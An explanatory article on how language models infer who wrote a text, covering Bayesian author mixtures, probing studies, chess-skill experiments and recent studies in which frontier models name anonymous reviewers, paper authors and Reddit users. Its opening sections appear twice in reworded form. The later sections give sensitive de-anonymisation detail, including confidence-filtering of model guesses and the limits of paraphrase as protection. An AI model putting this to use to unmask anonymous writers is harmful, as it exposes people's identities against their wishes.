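# How language models infer an author from text, and how the inferred author changes what they write

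## What does it mean for a language model to infer an author?

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. Developers make one by repeatedly adjusting a neural network on a very large body of writing so that it gives more probability to the word that actually came next. They don't explicitly train it to identify who wrote each text. But the writer's identity strongly affects which word comes next, so a network that uses clues about the writer will predict better than one that doesn't.

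If the unfinished sentence "At the top of a high mountain, boiling water is" appears under the heading "Lecture notes, Dr Helen Marsh, Department of Physical Chemistry", a likely continuation is "cooler than at sea level, because the air pressure is lower". If it appears under "My science homework, by Tom, age 8", "hotter because it is nearer the sun" becomes a real possibility. A good predictor should shift some probability to that mistake, and to a spelling error or two, even if it could answer correctly, because the task is to predict what the writer wrote, and Tom may well have written something false.

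Each heading is a byline, an explicit statement of who wrote a text. A byline is one kind of author cue, meaning anything in a text that gives evidence about who wrote it, such as a name, the spelling, the vocabulary, a claimed job or the quality of the work so far. The latent author is the writer whom a model's predictions treat as the source of the text. Statisticians use "latent" for something that nobody observes directly. The latent author can be a type of writer, and need not exist. For Tom's homework, "a primary-school child" is specific enough, although current models can sometimes infer a real name, which is the subject of *Frontier models need only one text* (2026).

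### Base models, assistants and four roles

Prediction of this kind is the first stage of training, called pre-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses the term base model for a network that has been through only this stage. Base models complete text and do not follow instructions, as the researchers' guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. Given the text "Write a poem about rain", a base model may well continue with a second exercise, as if the text came from a worksheet.

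Post-training turns the pre-trained network into one that answers requests. Developers first train it on instructions paired with good responses, still by next-word prediction. Then they collect human judgements of its responses and use reinforcement learning to make the preferred kinds more likely. The resulting model replies as a character, the Assistant. According to what Marks and colleagues call the persona selection model, pre-training teaches a network to portray many characters, and post-training selects and refines this one.

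Post-training makes models somewhat worse at prediction. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting vs. Acting* that models trained on human feedback get worse at predicting arbitrary documents. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on records of human behaviour. The base model predicted people better in almost every pairing, though the average gap was small. So reasoning about ideal next-word prediction fits base models best and applies only partly to assistants.

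Assistants also bring more people into the picture. The same job title can attach to four different roles:

| Role | Who that is | A cue about that role |
|---|---|---|
| Document author | The writer of the text that the model is continuing | "By Ana Ruiz, pharmacologist", at the top of a leaflet |
| Asker | The person who wrote the request | "I'm a pharmacologist. What is the maximum dose?" |
| Speaker | The character whose reply the model is producing, normally the Assistant | "You are a pharmacologist. What is the maximum dose?" |
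| Cited source | A person or model that the prompt credits with a claim or an answer | "A pharmacologist told me 4 grams. Is that right?" |

On the leaflet, the title "pharmacologist" is evidence of the skill of the person whose words come next. When the pharmacologist is the one asking the question, that person has already finished writing. Their skill may be a reason to reply in technical terms, but it is much less clearly a reason for the reply to be more correct. The instruction "You are a pharmacologist" describes the character who is about to reply. In the last row, the title is evidence about whether a claim is true. We can learn little about the other three roles from an experiment on one of them.

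Documents also describe people who did not write them. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) reports an experiment in which a version of GPT-3 continued a short passage about Pat, who watches a demonstration with a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the passage called Pat a physicist, the model wrote that Pat predicted the two would fall at the same rate. When the passage described Pat as new to the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat predicted the ball would land first, then added that this was incorrect and explained why. The latent author of the passage still had the physics right when Pat was wrong.

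### What the author is worth to a predictor

The LessWrong essay *Truesight* argues informally that models have an incentive to infer the author because who is writing is the strongest predictor of the next words. It also admits that most of the evidence that models can do this was anecdotal, and lists more ordinary explanations for the striking cases. The text may simply describe the writer ("As a German engineer..."), a company name or the formatting may identify the writer, or the model may have memorised that author's work.

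Delasalles, Lamprier and Denoyer (2019), in *Learning Dynamic Author Representations with Temporal Language Models*, measured how much knowing the author improves a model's predictions. They trained a small recurrent network, which reads text in order and updates an internal state as it goes, on scientific papers and on New York Times articles, once with the text alone and once with a learned code for each author added. The author code lowered perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each step, from 53.8 to 48.0 on the papers and from 112.4 to 100.1 on the news articles, about 11% in both cases. The predictions evidently depend more on the preceding words than on the author code.

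Still, 11% at each step compounds. Over a hundred words of a typical paper, the network with the author code gives the real text a probability about 90,000 times higher than the network without it. A modern model would probably gain less from the author code, since it can infer more about the writer from the text itself.

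## What does it mean for a language model to infer an author?

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and gives a probability to everything that could come next. Developers make one by repeatedly adjusting a neural network on a very large body of writing so that it gives more probability to the word that actually followed. Nobody tells the network to work out who wrote each text, but the writer's identity strongly affects the next word, so picking up clues about the writer improves the network's predictions.

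If the unfinished sentence "At the top of a high mountain, boiling water is" appears under the heading "Lecture notes, Dr Helen Marsh, Department of Physical Chemistry", a likely continuation is "cooler than at sea level, because the air pressure is lower". If it appears under "My science homework, by Tom, age 8", then "hotter because it is nearer the sun" becomes a real possibility. A good predictor should shift some probability to that mistake, and to a spelling error or two, even if it knows enough chemistry to give the right answer. Its task is to predict what the writer wrote, and Tom may well have written something false.

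Each heading is a byline, an explicit statement of who wrote a text. A byline is one kind of author cue. An author cue is anything in a text that bears on who wrote it: a name, the spelling, the vocabulary, a claimed job, the quality of the work so far. The latent author is the writer whom a model's predictions treat as the source of the text. Statisticians call something "latent" when nobody observes it directly. The latent author can be a type of writer, and need not exist. For Tom's homework, "a primary-school child" is enough, although current models can sometimes infer a writer's real name. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) covers this ability.

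### Base models, assistants and four roles

Training starts with this kind of prediction, in a stage called pre-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls a network that has only been pre-trained a base model. The researchers' guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that base models complete text and do not follow instructions. Given the text "Write a poem about rain", a base model may well continue with a second exercise, as though the text were part of a worksheet.

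Post-training turns the pre-trained network into one that answers users. Developers first train it on instructions paired with good responses, still by having it predict the next word. Then they collect human judgements of its responses and train it to produce the preferred kinds more often. The trained network replies as a character, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues describe a view they call the persona selection model, in which pre-training teaches a network many characters and post-training selects and refines the Assistant.

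Post-training, the second stage, makes models somewhat worse at prediction. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, found that models trained on human feedback get worse at predicting arbitrary documents. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on records of human behaviour. The base model predicted people better in almost every pairing, though the average gap was small. So reasoning about ideal next-word prediction applies best to base models and only partly to assistants.

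Assistants also bring more people into the picture. The same job title can attach to any of four roles:

| Role | Who that is | A cue about that role |
|---|---|---|
| Document author | The writer of the text that the model is continuing | "By Ana Ruiz, pharmacologist", at the top of a leaflet |
| Asker | The person who wrote the request | "I'm a pharmacologist. What is the maximum dose?" |
| Speaker | The character whose reply the model is producing, normally the Assistant | "You are a pharmacologist. What is the maximum dose?" |
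| Cited source | A person or model that the prompt credits with a claim or an answer | "A pharmacologist told me 4 grams. Is that right?" |

On the leaflet, the title "pharmacologist" is evidence of the skill of the person whose words come next. When the asker is the pharmacologist, the title describes someone who has finished writing, which may be a reason to reply in technical terms but is much less obviously a reason for the reply to be more correct. The instruction "You are a pharmacologist" describes the character who is about to reply. When the asker quotes a pharmacologist, the title is evidence about whether the quoted claim is true. We can learn little about the other three roles from an experiment on one of them.

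Documents also describe people who did not write them. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) gave a version of GPT-3 a short passage in which Pat watches a demonstration with a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the passage called Pat a physicist, the model wrote that Pat predicted the two would fall at the same rate. When it described Pat as new to the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat predicted the ball would land first, then added that this was incorrect and explained why. The latent author of the passage still had the physics right even when Pat did not.

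### What the author is worth to a predictor

The essay *Truesight*, on the forum LessWrong, argues informally that inferring the author helps a model predict text, because nothing predicts the next words better than who is writing them. It also concedes that most of the evidence that models can identify authors from their text was anecdotal, and it lists more ordinary explanations for the striking cases. The text may state the fact ("As a German engineer..."), a company name or the formatting may reveal the writer, or the model may have memorised that author's work.

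A language model's predictions probably depend more on the preceding words than on the author's identity. In *Learning Dynamic Author Representations with Temporal Language Models*, Delasalles, Lamprier and Denoyer (2019) trained a recurrent network (one that reads a text in order and carries a running internal state) on scientific papers and on New York Times articles, with and without a learned code for each author. Adding the code reduced perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among at each step, from 53.8 to 48.0 on the papers and from 112.4 to 100.1 on the news articles, about 11% in both cases.

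Still, the 11% difference compounds with each word, so over a hundred words of a typical paper, the network with the author code gives the real text a probability about 90,000 times higher than the network without it. A modern model would probably gain less from such a label, since it can infer more about the writer from the text itself.

Other researchers have made the author part of the prediction task. *Human Language Modeling* (2022) defines a version of next-word prediction that depends on the state of the person writing. *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (2026) tries this on a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), using each author's earlier texts as context. The training helped on several tasks, though the paper leaves open its full effect in larger models.

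### The formula for an ideal predictor

Most text carries no author code, and a predictor has to spread its bets over the people who might have written it. Probability theory gives the exact rule. Writing *a* for a possible author:

P(next words | text so far) = Σ over *a* of P(*a* | text so far) × P(next words | text so far, *a*)

The first factor is the posterior, the probability of each author given the cues in the text. The second is the probability that this author, having written the text so far, would write a given continuation. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) labels the two factors "infer latent" and "condition on the latent".

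The formula entered this literature through Xie, Liang and colleagues' *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), which explains how a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. The hidden variable there is a "concept" that governs a whole document, such as the tendency of a short biography to go from name to nationality to occupation. *PICLe* (2024) uses the same equation with personas in place of concepts. Xie and colleagues also proved that if the true concept is distinct enough from its rivals, each further example multiplies the rivals' weight by a factor that averages below one, so their weight shrinks exponentially and the predictor in effect selects the true concept. By the same reasoning, a long text in a consistent style should leave little doubt about the type of author, provided that the types write differently.

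The formula is an identity, so correct probabilities satisfy it whatever mechanism produced them. Even an enormous lookup table with the right numbers would satisfy it. The formula therefore describes ideal prediction, but it does not show that a network keeps a list of authors, computes a posterior over them and takes a weighted sum. Xie and colleagues assume that their model fits the training distribution exactly, which lets them derive what such a model must output but leaves open how closely a real network matches those outputs.

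For example, suppose that experts write 20% of the answers on a forum and are right 90% of the time, while novices write the other 80% and are right 50% of the time. With no cue about the author, the chance that the next answer is correct is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 58%.

Suppose the odds that the author is an expert rather than a novice start at 1 to 4. The text then contains a technical term that an expert is five times more likely to use, which multiplies the odds by five, giving 5 to 4. A misspelling that a novice is four times more likely to make then divides the odds by four, giving 5 to 16.

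| Text so far | Odds, expert to novice | Posterior for expert | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 1 : 4 | 20% | 58% |
| Technical term | 5 : 4 | 56% | 72% |
| Technical term and misspelling | 5 : 16 | 24% | 60% |

One misspelling cancels most of the gain from the technical term, even though spelling has nothing to do with the question. However many cues there are, the last column stays between 50% and 90%, because novices in the mixture score 50% and experts score 90%. A byline works the same way. If experts are a hundred times more likely than novices to put "Dr" at the top of a post, seeing it raises the probability that the author is an expert from 20% to 96%, and the expected accuracy to 88%. The author may still be a novice, since novices can type "Dr" too.

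The multiplication is valid only if the cues are independent given the type of author. Experts who use the term must misspell words exactly as often as experts who avoid it, and the same must hold for novices. Real cues seldom meet this condition. Suppose the text contains a second technical term that experts are also five times as likely as novices to use. Treating it as independent evidence raises the posterior probability of an expert from 56% to 86%. But if the two terms always appear together in a stock phrase, the second adds no information and the posterior should stay at 56%. A predictor that counts both terms will therefore overestimate the probability that the author is an expert.

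The 58% is the chance of a correct answer if we sample answers in proportion to their probability. Many experiments take the single likeliest answer instead, and then a cue can either flip the answer or have no visible effect. Suppose novices share a misconception about a yes-or-no question and get it right only 20% of the time. With no cue, the correct answer has a probability of 34%, so the likeliest answer is wrong. The technical term raises that probability to 59%, which makes the correct answer the likeliest. The misspelling then lowers it to 37%, and the likeliest answer is wrong again. On a question that 70% of novices get right, the correct answer would remain the likeliest throughout, so such an experiment would not detect any effect from the same cues.

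### Andreas's encyclopedia

Experiments are needed to tell whether a network trained only on text comes to behave like the ideal predictor. Andreas split the proposal into two claims. The first is that language models, while predicting the next word, sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text. The second is that these representations then cause the predictions, just as a writer's state of mind causes what they write. The first claim could be true of a model and the second false, if the model represented the author but never used that information to make its predictions.

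To show how both could happen, Andreas invented an encyclopedia made up of simple propositions like "cats are mammals". A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, even where the two sets contradict each other. The three types are equally common. Each article has a single author and consists of ten propositions that its author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 of these articles, without author labels, and trained a small recurrent network on them (an LSTM with a 512-number internal state).

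We can work out what the ideal predictor does here if we assume that the two belief sets are equally large and do not overlap. Before the first statement, each type has a probability of one third. One statement from set A rules out the B-type author and leaves A-type at two thirds and O-type at one third, because an O-type author would have drawn from set A only half the time. The next statement then has a five-sixths probability of coming from set A. After five A statements in a row, the probability of an A-type author is 97%, but a single B statement at any point reduces it to zero.

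The trained network behaved much like this. Of the articles it generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author, about the same proportions as in the training set. Like the encyclopedia as a whole, the network's output contradicted itself from one article to the next, but within an article it mostly kept to one author's beliefs.

Andreas then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that tests whether some fact can be read from a network's internal activity. Using the network's state at the fifth token (the unit of text the network reads), the probe identified the type of author for 98% of articles it had not seen. That may be the highest accuracy possible. If each statement is one token, an O-type author draws all five statements from a single set one time in sixteen, and the text then doesn't reveal the author's type.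 O-type authors write a third of the articles, so about 2% of all articles should be impossible to classify correctly.

To test the second claim, Andreas averaged the network's internal states over A-type articles, set its starting state to that average, and let it write. It produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text the rest of the time. Nobody had trained the network to take instructions about authorship, but the quantity that encoded the author also influenced which type of text it wrote.

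According to Andreas, the network as a whole has no coherent view of its little world and is not an A-type author, but it can act like one in the right internal state. When it starts from scratch, it has no particular author to imitate. The first few statements it happens to sample establish one, and later statements are consistent with that author. A model's own output thus becomes a cue about the author for whatever it writes next.

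### From three clean types to real text

The encyclopedia is only a proof of possibility. Its authors differ only in which propositions they accept, and the text consists entirely of those propositions, so identifying the type of author is the same as identifying the content of the article. A network that had merely learned which statements appear together would pass every test above. In real writing, different types of author may write about the same subject, as when a cardiologist and a worried patient write about the same drug, and one author may write very different texts, such as a journal article and a birthday card.

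The cues are also much clearer than those in real text. One B statement rules out an A-type author, whereas a real misspelling only shifts the odds a little. Andreas also knew in advance that there were three types. Nobody has such a list for the web, where types of author overlap and a page may have an editor, several contributors and quoted text. A probe can only look for categories the researcher chooses, so a high score shows that a distinction can be read from the network's internal state, but not that the network divides writers that way.

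Andreas himself notes that people write to achieve things and that their beliefs are too complicated for a list. His example of a harder case is a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". To continue it well, a model has to predict what else someone who believes this would believe, although hardly anyone in the training data believes it. His paper also opens with a failure in which a version of GPT-3 wrote that someone had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother's death, then described the mother making it for them as a child. No author with a coherent set of memories would write that passage. Models in 2026 rarely make such bad mistakes, but the example shows that text can be fluent without a consistent author behind it.

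Later experiments tested how much text a network needs to infer its source. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training*, trained networks on strings from 32 artificial grammars, each defined by five hidden two-way choices. Some networks saw labels for those choices on half the training strings, and others saw no labels. Given a five-token prompt, the networks trained without labels continued the string grammatically 81% of the time, compared with 7% for networks that had seen three of the five labels and 0% for those that had seen all five. Most of the gap closed with prompts of ten tokens or more. A network that is often told the source has less pressure to learn to infer it from a short text, and training on ordinary web text applies that pressure constantly because most of it is unlabelled.

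*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) tested whether networks do anything like this arithmetic. The researchers trained transformers, the design behind current language models, with only 4,051 parameters each, on strings generated by a hidden cause with two visible effects. An ideal reader adds the evidence from the two effects on a logarithmic scale, so effects that agree count double and effects that conflict cancel, just as when multiplying the odds for the experts and novices. The networks approximately matched this ideal, even on combinations withheld from training, where their errors were larger but still far below chance level. When the researchers altered the internal quantity that represented the belief about the hidden cause, the predictions changed roughly as Bayes's rule requires.

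That sort of check requires a setting small enough for someone to calculate the right answer. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that nobody knows the true posterior for natural language, so good predictions alone cannot show whether a model is doing real Bayesian computation or using learned rules of thumb. The difference may not matter for most practical purposes, but it would matter when a text combines cues in a way the training data never did, because a rule of thumb could then go wrong where the calculation would not.

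Chess games have real human authors and an objective measure of their skill. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a network to predict the next character in records of 16 million online games. The text did not include the players' ratings, but a probe on the network's activations could tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same probe reached 69.3% on an untrained network with random weights, so training added about 21 points.

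The network's estimate of the players' skill also affected how it played. Karvonen computed the direction in the network's internal activity that separates strong games from weak ones. Subtracting it cut the network's win rate against a weak chess engine from 69.6% to 11.9%. Adding it barely helped in normal games, but in games that began with 20 random moves it raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests this may be because random moves look like the work of poor players, and the network continues the game as poor players would. If so, the network was using the quality of the earlier moves as a cue about the author, and it could play better than it did.

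*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender et al., 2026) tested that last point directly using Maia-2, a network that predicts human chess moves and takes the players' ratings as an input, much like a byline. The researchers chose positions where it blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to the queen, were about 96% accurate at every rating, so the network still represented the threat when it played the novice's blunder. In the lowest rating band, it chose the best move 14.4% of the time, and 82.8% after the researchers retrained only its final layer. A network that writes like a weak author may have knowledge it doesn't use, as a good predictor of Tom's homework would.

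A web address is the closest thing to a controlled byline for real prose. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's site name before its text for the first 90% of training and left it off for the rest. On a test of common-sense knowledge, their model scored 60.9% when the questions followed the name of a trivia site, 53.6% when they followed that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, and 54.7% with no name. A site is less specific than an author, but these results fit the formula's prediction.

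The same experiment included a model trained on the text without the labels. Giving this model a site name suited to each task raised its average score over ten tasks only from 55.7% to 55.8%. A label works as an author cue only if the model has learned in training to associate it with a way of writing. But the unlabelled model did produce less toxic text after Wikipedia's address, perhaps because that address often appears in ordinary web pages.

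## How well can models tell who wrote a text?

Authorship attribution, the task of working out who wrote a text, is much older than language models. The best-known case concerns *The Federalist*, 77 newspaper essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the US Constitution. Historians agree on who wrote most of the essays, but the surviving lists of authors disagree on whether Hamilton or Madison wrote 12 of them.

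In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, Mosteller and Wallace (1963) counted words to try to determine whether Hamilton or Madison wrote the disputed Federalist papers. Sentence length couldn't distinguish the two men, whose averages were 34.55 and 34.59 words. Nor could the word "war", because its frequency depends on the subject. They therefore relied mostly on small words such as "by", "to" and "upon", which a writer uses at a fairly steady rate whatever the subject. The most useful was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison about once per six thousand.

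At those rates, a 2,000-word essay would contain "upon" six times on average if Hamilton wrote it and 0.33 times if Madison did. The Poisson formula, which describes counts of rare events, gives the probability of seeing the word exactly *k* times as λ^k e^(−λ) / k!, where λ is the average count per essay.

| Times "upon" appears | Probability if Hamilton wrote it | Probability if Madison wrote it | Likelihood ratio |
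|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 72% | 289 to 1 for Madison |
| 1 | 1.5% | 24% | 16 to 1 for Madison |
| 2 | 4.5% | 4.0% | 1.1 to 1 for Hamilton |
| 3 | 8.9% | 0.44% | 20 to 1 for Hamilton |

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the count is under one author than under the other. If the two men were equally likely beforehand, it equals the posterior odds. Each extra "upon" multiplies the odds in Hamilton's favour by 18, because he used the word 18 times as often. Other words have their own ratios, and all the ratios can be multiplied together under the same independence condition as the cues about experts and novices.

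The formula fits Hamilton's use of "upon" and "any" well but fits "his" badly, because the rate of "his" varies a lot from one piece of writing to the next. For such words, Mosteller and Wallace tried a distribution that allows more extreme counts, so that an unusual count shifts the odds less.

Mosteller and Wallace concluded that Madison wrote all 12 disputed *Federalist* essays. According to Time magazine, the comparison relied on 30 key words, and the odds were 80 to 1 even for the least certain essay. Historians had already been moving towards Madison on other evidence. But *The Non-Traditional Case for the Authorship of the Twelve Disputed "Federalist" Papers* questions how firm the statistics are. There are far fewer undisputed essays by Madison than by Hamilton, and Mosteller and Wallace made up the shortage partly by cutting Madison's 40,000-word work on neutral trade into 20 pieces.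 The critique also cites nearly a thousand small changes that editing made to the essays, which are a problem for a method that depends on small words.

### A language model in place of word counts

Counting a few dozen chosen words leaves out almost everything else in the text, but a language model can make the same comparison using every word.

Huang, Murakami and Grieve (2024), in *ALMs*, trained a separate copy of GPT-2, an early and fairly small language model, on each candidate's known writing. They then measured the perplexity of an unsigned text under every copy and chose the candidate whose copy gave the lowest. The lowest perplexity means the highest probability for that text, so with equal priors this is the choice given by Bayes's rule. The method identified the correct author 83.6% of the time among 50 bloggers and 74.9% of the time among 50 news writers, where guessing would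 score 2%. On the news articles, an older method that counts short sequences did slightly better, at 76.7%.

Huang and colleagues use the word "baseball" to explain why every word can help identify an author. Stylometry would normally exclude it as a topic word. It is weak evidence of who wrote an article about baseball, since every candidate would use it there. But in an essay about something else, most candidates' models would give a baseball metaphor a low probability, while the model of a candidate who is fond of such metaphors would give it a higher one. The drawback of using every word is that topics can also help identify the author, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may benefit from authors who keep to the same subjects.

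One large model can replace the fifty small ones. In *A Bayesian Approach to Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Authorship Attribution*, Hu, Zheng and Huang (2024) gave the base model Llama-3-70B a text by one candidate, then the line "Here is the text from the same author:", then the unsigned text. They recorded the probability the model assigned to the unsigned text and repeated this for each candidate. In their worked example, an unsigned film review has a log probability of −958.41 after a review by Author 1 and −964.51 after one by Author 2. Both figures are large and negative because they sum the log probabilities of all the words in the review, and only the difference of 6.1 matters. The unsigned review is therefore e^6.1, or about 446, times more probable after Author 1's review than after Author 2's. If these are the only two candidates and they were equally likely beforehand, the probability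 that Author 1 wrote the review is 99.8%.

That figure probably overstates the certainty. It assumes that a single review is enough for the model to learn each author's style, and that none of the gap comes from similar subject matter. In 100 trials with ten candidates and one sample from each, the method chose the right film reviewer 85% of the time. With 50 candidates, it was right 76% of the time.

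When Hu and colleagues removed the line telling the model that one person wrote both texts, its accuracy fell from 85% to 70%, so the line had made the model rely more on the sample's style. The chat version of the same model scored 79% when the researchers compared its probabilities but only 31% when they asked it which candidate wrote the text. Evidently, a model's predictions can depend on the author in a way that its answers don't show.

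None of this separates style from topic. A critic who only reviews horror films is easy to match with another horror review. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *LLM One-Shot Style Transfer for Authorship Attribution and Verification* by first having a model rewrite every text in a neutral style. They then showed a second model both versions of a candidate's text, followed by the neutral version of the unsigned text, and scored the candidate by how much probability the model gave to the unsigned text's original wording. Since the neutral version already supplied the content, the candidate's example could help mainly with style. On fan fiction where the real author might not be among the candidates, the best version of this method was right 74.7% of the time, against 59.4% for STAR, a system trained specifically to recognise authors. STAR did better on collections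 where topic helps identify the author and worse where the researchers had held the topic constant, so some of what such systems learn as style must be subject matter.

Memorisation is another confound. In *Looking for the inner music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) trained models to assign single sentences of 20 to 50 words to one of 27 novelists. The two best models were right more than half the time overall, but only about 24% of the time, or about 6.5 times chance, on novels withheld from this training. One of them, a small Llama-3 model, seemed to draw on text it had memorised in pre-training. Hicke and Mimno also found that small grammatical words were no more useful to the models than content words, although stylometrists have favoured grammatical words for sixty years.

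### Asking for a name

All these methods need a list of candidate authors and a sample of each one's writing. But a large model has already been pre-trained on writing by many people, so in principle we can just ask it who wrote a text.

This ability drew public attention in April 2026, when the journalist Kelsey Piper described her tests of it in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 named Piper as the most likely author of 125 words from an unpublished column about a television series. ChatGPT guessed Matt Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander, both well-known bloggers. Claude also named her as the author of a school progress report, a film review, part of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. To check whether her account details were giving her away, she repeated the test through the developer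 interface and had a friend run it on his own computer, with the same result.

Kelsey Piper's test proves little because it covers only one writer, and she is close to the easiest case there is, having published online under her own name for her whole adult life. She also chose the texts, and all those in the main series were her own, so the series could not show how often a model names her for other people's writing. Claude did so at least once, when its wrong guesses about messages by a friend who publishes little included Piper herself. A reader of the article suggested that Claude might favour her because she is known for testing models this way. Another reader had a list of favourite writers in their account settings and at first got names from that list. They got Piper consistently only after deleting it.

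In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could identify thousands of writers. They gave a model one text at a time, with no web access or other tools, no list of candidates and no writing samples for comparison. They asked it for a name, the evidence for it and a confidence level.

The team chose the 18,677 texts so that the models could not just remember who had written them. The largest set consists of 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, which never published the reviews or the reviewers' names. Only one co-author, who had helped run the conference, handled these reviews. Six researchers contributed another 398 private reviews that they had written themselves. The other texts appeared online after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic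 released Claude Opus 5.5. The team removed bylines and biographies but left in subtler clues, such as writers citing their own work.

| Texts (number) | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews (15,136) | 55% | 49% | 38% | 22% | 5% |
| Other private reviews (398) | 56% | 41% | 41% | 9% | 3% |
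| Research papers, any co-author (120) | 46% | 35% | 32% | 23% | 8% |
| Stories (206) | 32% | 20% | 19% | 23% | 2% |
| Reddit comments (1,258) | 31% | 17% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Public peer reviews (1,559) | 21% | 15% | 17% | 13% | 6% |

An accuracy of 55% is far above chance, since a random guess from the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers would almost never be right. Desai and colleagues accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names, and requiring an exact match lowers the score to 50%. When they gave Fable 5.2 the public list to choose from, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. The highest possible score with the list was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off it.

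The low score on public peer reviews is partly due to the use of AI to write them. A detector classified 770 of the 1,559 reviews as AI-written, and Fable 5.2 correctly identified the reviewer for 3.5% of those, compared with 39% of the rest.

These percentages don't apply to people in general. The conference reviewers are researchers in a field that publishes almost everything online. The Reddit comments are all at least 200 words long. Results also vary by forum, from 79% in one about the programming language C++ to 13% in one about anthropology. Active users contributed more of the comments, and averaging over users instead of comments lowers Fable 5.2's result from 31% to 24%.

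The study also counts wrong names, which Piper's main series could not do. On the texts from public sources, Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of 25% or more in a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. Only 0.3% of all its answers were wrong with a stated confidence of 80% or more. Someone trying to identify anonymous writers could therefore ignore its answers below 25% confidence and mostly trust the rest. The same approach would fail with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which stated at least 25% confidence in 72% of its answers and was right in 7% of those.

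The number of authors a model correctly names depends heavily on how it is asked. Desai and colleagues tested Fable 5.2 on 500 Reddit comments, with familiar accounts over-represented. Asked a one-line question through Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, it named someone for 34 comments and was right 22 times. Given the full prompt through the developer interface, it named someone for 480 and was right 181 times. Most of the difference came from refusals, usually on the grounds that a wrong name could harm someone. A model that names nobody may still be able to infer who wrote the text, as with the Llama models that did badly when asked outright.

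### Topic, citations and style

A model could name the author of a paper just by knowing who works on the subject. To measure this, Desai and colleagues took 34 new papers that a detector judged to be human-written. They gave Opus 5.5 either five keywords or the title and abstract, and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors for 12% of the papers when given the keywords, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When it was given the full text and asked who wrote it, it named one for 76%.

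With only 34 papers, the rise from 53% to 76% amounts to eight papers. We can't credit all of it to style, because the full text also contains citations, methods and a more exact account of the problem, and the question had changed as well. The rise from 12% to 53% is also informative, since even a short abstract contains both a specific research problem and a sample of the authors' prose.

Peer reviews allow a cleaner comparison, since many specialists could have reviewed the same paper. Given the title and abstract of the paper under review, Opus 5.5 correctly identified the reviewer 2% of the time. Given the review itself, it was right 28% of the time, excluding reviews that looked AI-written. So the model needs the reviewer's own text, but it could be recognizing either an objection the reviewer often raises or the way they phrase things.

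Reviewers often ask for citations of their own work, which is a strong clue to who they are. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of the public reviews that cited the reviewer's work and in 17% of those that did not. Only 106 reviews contained such a citation, but they accounted for about a quarter of its correct answers in that set. Among the research papers, where most authors did not cite themselves, it named the author in 72% of those with a self-citation and 42% of those without.

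Longer texts are easier to attribute, as we would expect if the evidence adds up word by word. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, though each group had only about 30 stories. The authorial language models that Huang and colleagues trained needed about 40 tokens to reach 70% accuracy on blogs and about 400 on news articles, with just 50 candidates.

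The researchers also had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text to disguise the author while keeping the meaning, then asked Argon and Opus 5.5 to name the author again. On the private reviews from the six researchers, accuracy fell from about 41% to 15% for both models. Opus 5.5 fell from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments, but only from 35% to 31% on research papers. If the rewriting removed most of the style and left the content alone, the models must rely heavily on style to recognise a reviewer and mostly on content to recognise who wrote a research paper. The researchers did not run the strongest model, Fable 5.2, on the rewritten texts, so paraphrasing may protect authors less than these figures suggest.

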